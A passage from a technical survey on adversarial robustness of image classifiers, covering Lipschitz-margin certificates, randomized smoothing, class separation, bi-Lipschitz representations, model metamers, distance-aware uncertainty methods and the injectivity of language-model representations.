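Here R is a distance the user chooses, and Gⱼ(R) is the steepest slope of the gap fᵢ − fⱼ within R of x. The proof uses the fact that the gap shrinks along the straight line from x to x + δ by at most the line's length times the steepest slope on it, so dividing the gap at x by Gⱼ(R) gives a safe distance. Gⱼ(R) bounds the slope only within R of x, so the guarantee cannot exceed R. A larger R raises this cap but may include steeper regions, so the user chooses R to balance the two effects.

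For the steep function at x = 0.1, an R of 0.398 keeps the ball on the flat part, where the slope is zero. The guaranteed radius is then 0.398, compared with a true value of 0.4. Because the formula uses gaps between scores, adding the same amount to every score does not change the bound. The bound is exact for linear classifiers.

Hein and Andriushchenko derived local bounds on the Lipschitz constant for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for networks with one hidden layer. In their experiments, these bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The same technique works for deeper networks in principle, but the computation it requires grows rapidly with depth.

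### Bounding L for a whole network

Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can't be found just by inspecting the trained weights. A quick way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of the layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector (its largest singular value). ReLU has a constant of 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a valid upper bound, but it can be too large because different layers may stretch different perturbations the most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. This error compounds with depth. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would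 shrink a certificate of 0.57 to about 0.0006.

The alternative is to design a network in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. Orthogonal matrices are the best choice for these layers because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, which makes the product bound tight. Brau and colleagues group the designs by where they apply the constraint. Some add a penalty to the training loss that pushes each matrix towards orthogonality, but this only brings the constant close to 1. Others compute the weights from unrestricted numbers using a formula that always produces a matrix that satisfies the constraint, such as dividing a matrix by its largest singular value. A newer approach changes the optimiser so that each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

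Requiring L = 1 excludes no classifier in principle, because dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant doesn't change its labels. It is less clear whether networks made entirely of layers with L = 1 can approximate every function with L = 1. Brau and colleagues report proofs for networks with one output and call the case of several outputs unknown. Training also has to produce large margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins has certified radii too small to be useful. A common loss penalises any training image whose margin falls below √2·L·ε.

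This scheme does not apply to attention layers, the central component of the transformers behind language models, because they multiply parts of the input by one another and so have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analyzing the model's layers. It adds random noise to many copies of x, runs any model on them and picks the most frequent label. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, because averaging over noise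 makes Φ⁻¹ of each label's probability change at a rate of at most 1/σ. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because p₁ and p₂ have to be estimated from samples, often thousands per image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches for ℓ2 perturbations.

The software that computes a certificate can also make it invalid. A standard routine for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

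### Separated classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether benchmark datasets contain images of different classes so close together that no model could classify both correctly and robustly. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels, after removing a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from two of the datasets.

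| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε, so balls of radius ε around images of different classes do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every input and keeps the correct label within r of it. They give each class the score

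fᵢ(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

and pick the class with the lowest score. An input of class y has a score of 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by a distance d changes each score by at most d/r. Within r, the score for y therefore stays at or below 1 and the others stay at or above 1. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the usual ε.

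Yang and colleagues present this as a result about functions with a small *local* Lipschitz constant of 1/r. But the triangle inequality holds everywhere, so each of their scores also has that constant globally, and multiplying the scores by r would make it 1. The classifier is robust because the classes are separated, not because the constant has a particular value.

The theorem counts against the view that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Earlier arguments for an unavoidable trade-off relied on classes that overlap or nearly touch, but the classes in these datasets appear to be farther apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only finite samples, so closer pairs may exist among images that nobody has collected. The classifier is also hard to build in practice, because it needs the distance from x to *every possible* image of a class, and a training set contains only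 some of them. A new cat photograph can easily lie closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

### Why robust classifiers are hard to learn

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show how large the gap can be between the existence of a robust classifier and the ability to learn one. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of tasks whose inputs have d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. Every coordinate except the last is randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of these signs. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign is the label.

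A model that uses the last coordinate has perfect ordinary accuracy, but a tiny perturbation can erase that coordinate. A robust model also exists, which rounds the other coordinates back to +1 or −1 and applies the rule, but learning the rule requires examples of nearly every pattern. With 50,000 examples, d is 23 and there are about 4.2 million patterns, so the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a robust learner can only guess. Prach and Lampert prove that every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family.

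Two inputs with different labels in this construction differ in at least one of the large coordinates, so they are at least 2 apart. The classes therefore satisfy the separation condition of Yang and colleagues with r = 1. Their theorem implies that a robust classifier exists, but no learner can find it from the available data.

CIFAR-10 is less extreme but has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert divided the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much variation between images each accounts for. Removing the 512 largest components leaves only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest reached about 85% test accuracy. These faint patterns predict the class well, but small perturbations can overwrite them. In another experiment, they kept the 16 largest components and the faint ones and removed those in between. Ordinary training still reached 86%,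 while robust accuracy was only 35%.

They also tested whether the networks were too weak for the task. A network with L = 1 could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly with certificates at ε = 1, but performed far worse on test images. The same architecture reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. The evidence points to a shortage of data more than of capacity, at least for networks and datasets of this size.

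### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The figures in the following table come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trained networks of up to two billion parameters with an optimiser that keeps their matrices orthogonal. The earlier results are from BRONet (Lai et al., 2025), except in the last row, where they are from an older network, LiResNet. All distances are ℓ2, and ordinary accuracy is in brackets.

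| Dataset | ε | Earlier certified accuracy | LipNeXt certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% (87.2%) | 81.7% (92.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% (87.2%) | 55.8% (92.7%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 49.1% (61.6%) | 55.2% (63.6%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.0% (41.2%) | 35.0% (45.5%) |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% (52.3%) | 41.2% (57.0%) |
| ImageNet | 1 | 14.2% (18.8%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |

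These radii are very small. An ℓ2 distance of 36/255 is about 0.14. Spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each entry by about two-thirds of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, ε = 1 also changes each entry by about two-thirds of a step. An attacker can concentrate the change in fewer pixels, but the guarantees are still far from covering every alteration a person would overlook.

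The CIFAR results also depend on extra training images from a generative model. Without them, quadrupling LipNeXt's size on CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. That fits Prach and Lampert's finding that data are the main constraint. On ImageNet at 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, but by only half a point when BRONet does, even though LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters.

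Brau and colleagues report that models without guarantees have reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. That figure is not comparable with those in the table because it comes from attacks limited by ℓ∞ distance.

### Networks with no useful Lipschitz bound

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, ask whether a model can be robust even if tiny input changes can move its representation R(x) arbitrarily far. It cannot if an attacker can move R(x) anywhere, so they study an attacker who can move it any distance, but only along a random line through R(x) or within a random subspace of a few dimensions.

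Even this attacker defeats every model that must always give a label. In a large enough ball around the data in representation space, at least one class occupies at most half the volume. From almost any example of that class, a random direction leads to a region the model assigns to another class with a probability of about one half or more. This holds however neatly the data cluster, because the model must also label all the empty space around the clusters.

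Allowing the model to abstain changes the result. Balcan and colleagues give R(x) the label of the nearest training example if that example lies within a threshold distance τ, and otherwise answer "don't know". The attacker now has to hit a small ball around a training example of the wrong class. If the nearest such example is at distance D from R(x), the representation has k dimensions and there are n training examples, a random line succeeds with a probability of at most

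n·(τ/D)^(k−1)

With 50,000 examples, k = 10 and τ one-tenth of D, the bound is 0.00005. It shrinks rapidly as k grows, and representations usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The threshold τ must not be so small that the model abstains on ordinary inputs. If ten balls of radius τ/2 cover 99% of the data and each contains at least 5% of it, about 140 training examples are enough to keep the abstention rate at or below 1% with 99% probability. More widely scattered data need a larger τ or many more examples.

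This is a weaker kind of robustness than the perturbation-bound definition requires. An attacker can still change the output from "cat" to "don't know", and in some applications forcing a refusal does enough harm. Assuming a random direction also favors the defender, because real attacks, such as the "ostrich" attack on AlexNet, search for a direction that leads to a chosen class. In their slides *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?* (2024), Balcan and colleagues answer "no" for a worst-case attacker and treat robustness as possible only when the attack directions are partly random and the model may abstain.

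## The converse requirement: close outputs only from close inputs

The converse requirement reverses the direction of a Lipschitz bound. With a tolerance of δ for outputs and ε for inputs, the condition is

if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ, then ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Each requirement has a contrapositive, an equivalent statement that swaps and negates its two halves. The contrapositive of the perturbation bound is that distant outputs come only from distant inputs. This sounds like the converse but adds nothing to the bound. The contrapositive of the converse is that distant inputs must receive distant outputs.

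A stronger version of the converse uses a single constant m > 0:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ m·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

Here m is a property of the whole map and is unrelated to the margin. If m is 2, outputs that are 0.1 apart can come only from inputs at most 0.05 apart. The bound also limits errors in recovering an input from its output, because the inverse map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/m.

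A map is **injective** if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Every map with a lower bound is injective, because equal outputs would force the distance between the inputs to be zero. But an injective map need not have a lower bound. For example, x ↦ x³ is injective, but it sends 0 and 0.01 to outputs only 0.000001 apart. The ratio of output distance to input distance approaches 0 as the inputs approach 0, so no positive m gives a lower bound.

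A map is **bi-Lipschitz** if it has both a lower and an upper bound:

m·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10, so a large m means little by itself. The ratio L/m does not depend on the scale of the scores. Its smallest possible value is 1, which occurs when the map scales every distance by the same factor.

### Four maps

Neither requirement implies the other. The table shows this for inputs between 0 and 1, with both tolerances set to 0.1.

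| Map | Largest output distance for inputs at most 0.1 apart | Largest input distance for outputs at most 0.1 apart | Perturbation bound | Converse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ↦ 0 | 0 | 1 | holds | fails |
| x ↦ x | 0.1 | 0.1 | holds | holds |
| x ↦ 100x | 10 | 0.001 | fails | holds |
| 0 below 0.5, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0.5 | fails | fails |

The result for x ↦ 100x depends on the tolerance. Its L and m are both 100, so it is bi-Lipschitz and passes if L only has to be finite. On the whole number line, x ↦ x + x³ meets the converse requirement but fails the forward one, whatever the tolerance. Its slope is never below 1, so m = 1, but the slope grows without limit, so no finite L exists.

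The last map in the table assigns the labels of a two-class classifier with a threshold of 0.5. It gives different outputs for 0.499 and 0.501 but the same output for 0.6 and 0.9.

Meeting the converse requirement does not protect a model from attack. A network whose representation is a copy of the input has L = m = 1, the best possible ratio. In the task that Prach and Lampert constructed, the last layer of such a network can rely on the tiny coordinate that reveals the label, so a tiny perturbation changes the answer.

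### Why classifiers fail the literal requirement

If the output is the label, any two distant inputs with the same label violate the converse requirement. The requirement is easier to meet with scores, because two images with the same label can have different scores. But a network that computes 1,000 scores from 150,528 pixel values must give identical scores to some pairs of very different images. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology, which guarantees that any continuous map from the surface of a ball in n + 1 dimensions to n numbers gives the same output for at least one pair of opposite points. For example, with n = 2, there are always two opposite points on the Earth's surface with the same temperature and air pressure.

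The case n = 1 is easy to prove. Given a continuous score on a circle, let g be the score at a point minus the score at the opposite point. Moving the point halfway round the circle swaps the two scores, which reverses the sign of g. Because g is continuous, it must be zero somewhere along the way, where the two opposite points have equal scores. The proof for larger n requires more advanced tools.

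To apply the theorem to images, start with a uniform grey image in which every pixel value is 0.5. Divide 150,150 of the values into 1,001 blocks of 150 and leave the other 378 unchanged. Then add an amount tᵢ to every value in block i, choosing the amounts so that

t₁² + t₂² + … + t₁₀₀₁² = 0.25

No tᵢ can be larger than 0.5 in size, so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The possible choices of t form the surface of a ball in 1,001 dimensions, and the network maps each of them continuously to 1,000 scores. Some t and its opposite −t must therefore produce identical scores. The two images differ by 2tᵢ at each of the 150 values in block i, so their ℓ2 distance is

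√(150 × 4 × 0.25) = √150 ≈ 12.2

The theorem also holds for the surface of a cube, where the largest |tᵢ| is exactly 0.5. The two images are then at least 12.2 apart, and every value in some block is 0 in one image and 1 in the other, so their ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

These distances are large compared with the perturbations that researchers use in training. The ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* were trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 3.0 on the same pixel scale, about a quarter of 12.2. For ℓ∞ training, *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual limits of 4/255 for subsets of ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A change of 4/255 in every entry of a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

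The argument uses only the continuity of the scores, which standard networks have before, during and after training, so no training method can remove every such pair. But the images in these pairs are patterns of grey blocks, for which the true labelling c has no sensible value. The theorem shows that the converse cannot hold over all possible images. It does not settle whether a version of the converse could hold for photographs.

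### Matching the representations of unlike images

A weaker and more useful version of the converse requires images with close representations to have similar content. Two photographs of a cat taken from different sides can satisfy this even though their pixel values are far apart.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂ and used gradient descent to find a change δ to the source that minimised

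‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

They ran this search on two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, one trained normally and one trained to resist perturbations. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, an attack with ε = 3.0 reduced the normally trained network's accuracy from 98.01% to 4.74% and the robust network's from 92.39% to 81.91%.

With the ordinary network, the altered image usually still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. With the robust network, the altered image came to resemble the target, whether it started as one of various source images or as random noise, and even when the target came from a class absent from the training data.

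Engstrom and colleagues then limited the size of δ. A small change to the source could bring its representation in the ordinary network close to the target's. For the robust network, a close match required a change much larger than the 3.0 used in training. Even when the limit was too tight for a good match, recognisable features of the target appeared in the image.

Part of this result follows from the perturbation bound alone. If the representation moves at most L times as far as the input, then moving it a distance D requires an input change of at least D/L. In a robust network with a small L, matching a target's representation therefore requires a large input change from any source image. But the bound does not determine what the matched image looks like, so the evidence for the converse is that the image resembles the target.

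This support is limited because the likeness was judged by eye on example images, and gradient descent finds only one of possibly many matches. The representation in ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, so the block argument, with 2,049 blocks of 73 values, shows that some two images at least 8.5 apart have identical representations, however the network was trained.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a decoder to reconstruct images from a classifier's score vector. The reconstructions for a robust classifier were good enough that a person glancing at one might mistake it for the original. The scores therefore retain much more than the class. However, a trained decoder can fill in details based on the photographs it was trained on, an objection that Engstrom and colleagues raise against earlier inversion methods.

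### Metamers

Psychologists who study colour vision have long worked with metamers, pairs of lights that differ physically but look identical. *MAME*, a recent study of human and machine vision, defines metamers more generally as physically different stimuli that a given system processes as equivalent. A metamer of a network violates the literal converse, and whether it also violates the weaker version depends on what people see in it.

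Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this question with human observers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from white noise and adjusted it until the activations it produced at a chosen stage of a network matched those produced by a natural image. They accepted the resulting image, called a metamer, only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network assigned both images to the same class. About twenty people in each experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

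People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten ordinary vision networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets, but did little better than chance on metamers from the last stages. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. The pattern was the same for two speech networks, where listeners had to pick a word from 793 options. Late metamers from networks trained without labels, and from networks trained to rely less on texture, were also hard to recognise, so neither labels nor a preference for texture explains the result.

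Training against adversarial perturbations made the metamers of vision networks easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Feather and colleagues note that this improvement was not guaranteed. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore more of the changes that people ignore, but the network may still ignore changes that people notice. Metamers from the late layers of the robust networks were still harder to recognise than natural images, and giving people 16 fixed options probably raised the recognition scores, since a badly distorted image can still suggest the right category.

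More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The version designed to reduce distortions from downsampling had much more recognisable metamers than the version that began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training helps, but that robustness itself is not the cause.

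### Inverted images and other networks

If two images have similar content, other networks should also produce similar outputs for them. Feather and colleagues found that people's ability to recognise one network's metamers closely matched other networks' ability to recognise them, which suggests that much of what each network ignores is specific to that network.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, studied the same issue with inverted images, made using the matching procedure of Engstrom and colleagues. Each source came from a different class than its target. Jones explains the purpose in the post *a better index of similarity* with two imaginary networks, one that detects cats' ears and one that detects cats' tails. Ears and tails usually appear together in photographs, so the two networks seem to agree. If the source is a toucan and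 the target is a cat, matching the representation in the tail network produces a toucan with a cat's tail, to which the ear network does not respond.

Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average similarity between networks, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images. Similarity rose with adversarial robustness, so Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations.

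Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this claim with four similarity measures and three datasets. They used networks with ℓ2 radii from 0 to 3, stopping at 1 for CIFAR-10 because its images are smaller. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this held for ordinary images by only one measure, though the trend on inverted images held for all three datasets.

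The inverted images from two other architectures also show this visual contrast. Images from ordinary networks looked almost exactly like the source, while those from robust networks contained parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish without its dark background. The weaker converse holds only partly in such a case, because the image with the fish's representation still contains much of the source.

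Similar representations did not lead to the same answers, either. The more robust two networks were, the less often they chose the same label on ordinary images. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer. When they replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the existing representations, agreement rose above its original level, but the networks lost accuracy and some robustness.

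### Why uncertainty estimates need a lower bound

Some researchers want a lower bound for a different reason, which is to help a classifier recognise when an input is unlike anything in its training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a weather chatbot that receives a question about something else. The bot should decline to answer, but an ordinary network's confidence depends on how far the input's representation lies from a decision boundary. The representation of a strange question can lie far from every boundary, in which case the bot answers confidently.

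Liu and colleagues assume that unfamiliar inputs may have whatever labels make the classifier's error largest. They show that the best strategy under several standard error measures is then to trust the trained model on familiar inputs and give every class equal probability on the rest. This requires measuring how far an input lies from the training data. If R(x) is the same for an unfamiliar input and a familiar one, no later layer can distinguish them.

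The SNGP method therefore has two parts. It replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as a representation moves away from those of the training examples. It is also designed to make the earlier layers bi-Lipschitz, so that distances between representations reflect distances between inputs.

The second part relies on *residual blocks*, which add a correction g(x) to their input to produce h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, where α is below 1. The correction can then cancel at most a fraction α of the distance between two inputs, or add at most that fraction to it:

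(1 − α)·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)·‖x − x′‖

A chain of k blocks has bounds of (1 − α)ᵏ and (1 + α)ᵏ. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, these are about 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, they are about 0.001 and 58, so the bounds allow the ratio between two distances to change by a factor of nearly 60,000. To keep α small, SNGP rescales a layer's weight matrix whenever its largest singular value exceeds a limit the user chooses.

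The table shows how well several networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images in Liu and colleagues' experiments, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested with SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested with CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested with SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-100, tested with CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
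| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Limited weights only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

On CIFAR-100, the two parts helped only in combination, as one would expect from the theory, but on CIFAR-10 each part helped by itself. SNGP was 95.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for the ordinary network, and took about a sixth of the ensemble's time per image.

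These results do not show that the whole network is bi-Lipschitz. The Wide ResNet in the experiments maps 3,072 pixel values to 640 numbers, and by the Borsuk–Ulam argument no such continuous map can have a lower bound over all images. Liu and colleagues require the bound only on realistic inputs, with a distance that reflects meaning. But the inequality for residual blocks uses the ordinary distance between vectors, so it applies equally to differences in background or lighting and to differences between a cat and a dog.

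*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) describes another method, DUQ, which is meant to control both bounds by penalising gradients that are too large or too small. DUQ then classifies an input by its distance from a central point for each class. Liu and colleagues object that in a residual network, the gradient penalty can push the correction g towards zero, so that the blocks merely copy their input.

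### Distinct is weaker than well separated

Language models appear to come closer to satisfying the literal converse, because their inputs are discrete. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer almost surely gives different prompts different representations at the last token (a word or part of a word).

The proof takes any two prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the model's weights. The model's components are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different representations. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the two prompts collide, meaning that they get the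 same representation. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the probability that any pair of them collides is also zero. Gradient descent cannot concentrate the weights on the set where collisions occur in a finite number of steps.

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem does not contradict this result, because it requires inputs that vary continuously. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a related distinction between actual text and arbitrary numerical inputs. Transformers are invertible only when their inputs are restricted to actual text. If arbitrary numerical inputs are allowed, an input generated to reproduce a model's output need not resemble the original.

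Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions by comparing 100,000 prompts in pairs, about five billion comparisons, and found none. The smallest distance in the last layer was 0.620 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.020 for Phi-4-mini. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 0.001. These are minimums over a sample, so adding prompts could lower them but not raise them.

Injectivity guarantees that different inputs have different representations, but not that those representations are far enough apart to be useful. On a finite set of prompts, an injective map always has a positive lower bound m, the smallest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct prompts, but m can be tiny. For example, the map x ↦ x/1,000,000,000 is injective with m equal to one billionth, and a little noise in its output makes the input unrecoverable.

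Nikolaou and colleagues show how the gap matters when recovering a prompt from a model's internal states. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small. Their theorem guarantees recovery from noisy states if the noise at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states for any two candidate tokens. If the closest two states are 0.6 apart, this guarantee covers noise below 0.3, but if they are 0.000002 apart, it covers only noise below 0.000001.

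The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them. The final representation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 7,800 tokens than possible representations, and some of those prompts must share a representation.

### What other authors call the converse

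Liu and colleagues associate adversarial robustness with the upper Lipschitz bound. They call a map with both bounds "distance preserving" and say the lower bound prevents unnecessary invariance. The follow-up paper *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) refers to smooth representations and raises the question of what role the bi-Lipschitz condition plays in very large networks. Engstrom and colleagues call representations that meet the weaker version "approximately invertible" and treat this property as a benefit of robustness rather than another kind of robustness.

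Two works use "robustness" for something closer to the converse. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) measure the extent to which two networks share invariances, using a method that Jones and colleagues developed independently. Robustness in this sense is a relation between networks, so it does not require close representations to come from close inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues use "robustness" for their recovery algorithm's tolerance of noise, which depends on distances between outputs. This is a property of the reconstruction of the input, and a classifier can permit accurate reconstruction even if a small perturbation changes the label it assigns.

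## The case for counting confident agreement on dissimilar inputs as robustness

Applied to labels, the converse requirement forbids a model from calling two very different photographs of a cat "cat". The argument for treating such agreement as a strength has four steps:

1. Members of one class can lie far apart in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance.
2. A classifier that labels them correctly must give them the same label.
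3. If it does so with high confidence, the differences in viewpoint, lighting and background have not misled it.
4. A model that large irrelevant differences do not mislead is hard to fool, and so it is robust.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that people barely notice when an image shifts by one pixel, although for most images this is a large change by any of the usual distances. An extreme case is a 32 by 32 image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The ℓ∞ distance is then 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √3072 ≈ 55, the largest possible for colour images of this size, yet the picture still shows the same stripes.

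The second step follows from what "correct" means. The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, because agreement on two inputs is little evidence of how the classifier treats any others. GoogLeNet could label two very different photographs "panda" and still label a slightly altered copy of one of them "gibbon".

### Two conditions on pairs of inputs

The argument becomes more precise if it covers all pairs of inputs x and y that have a true class:

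- **(i)** if c(x) = c(y), then h(x) = h(y)
- **(ii)** if c(x) ≠ c(y), then h(x) ≠ h(y)

Condition (i) forbids the model from splitting a class, and condition (ii) forbids it from merging two classes. Neither mentions distance.

| Model | (i) Same class, same label | (ii) Different classes, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Constant classifier | holds | fails |
| A separate label for every input | fails | holds |
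| Perfect model | holds | holds |
| Perfect model with "cat" and "dog" swapped | holds | holds |

Agreement alone does not make a model hard to fool, because a constant classifier gives any two inputs the same label, however dissimilar they are. In this argument, agreement therefore counts as robustness only when the shared label is correct.

Together, the two conditions mean that the model is correct everywhere, up to the names of the classes. Under condition (i), all members of a true class receive the same label, so a rule maps each true class to the model's label for it. Under condition (ii), no two classes share a label, so anyone who knows the rule can reverse it and recover c(x) from h(x) for every x. One example from each class is enough to learn the rule and correct the names.

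With the names corrected, such a model has no error-region risk at any ε.

Checking the conditions on pairs of test images is a much weaker test. Suppose there are two classes and a model labels 90% of each correctly. It gives two random members of one class the same label if it is right about both or wrong about both, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. It gives two random members of different classes different labels with the same probability. Both figures follow from the accuracy, so the pairs add no information about altered images. A model that labels 90% of each class incorrectly would also get 0.82 on both.

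A more useful test applies condition (i) to an image and its transformed versions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes such versions with a "model of natural variation" G(x, δ), where x is the image and δ controls the change. For rotation, δ is the angle. The requirement then becomes

h(G(x, δ)) = h(x) for every permitted δ

This resembles the perturbation-bound definition, but it replaces the ball around x with a set of rotated or shifted images. Rotation has a simple formula, whereas researchers may have to learn a model of snow, haze or changing light from data. The test requires no new labels as long as the permitted changes preserve the true class.

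### What confidence adds

The argument asks for *confident* agreement, as if confidence measured how hard an answer is to change. In a two-class model, 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, which corresponds to a margin of ln 99 ≈ 4.6. If L = 10, the margin certificate m/(√2·L) guarantees an ℓ2 radius of about 0.325. Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the confidence but not this radius:

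| Scores multiplied by | Confidence | Margin | L | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 0.46 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 99% | 4.6 | 10 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 9.2 | 20 | 0.325 |

Confidence can still rank inputs within one two-class model. Because L is the same for all of them, an input with higher confidence has a larger guaranteed radius.

A certificate of this kind also cannot explain agreement on dissimilar inputs. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance. With L = 10, guaranteeing a label that far away would require a margin of about 1,840. Such a guarantee would also be undesirable, because a ball of radius 130 around a cat photograph contains many photographs of other things, and the model would have to label them all "cat". A model that labels distant cats correctly needs a "cat" region with a complicated shape, and we can infer little about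 that shape from the model's confidence at two points.
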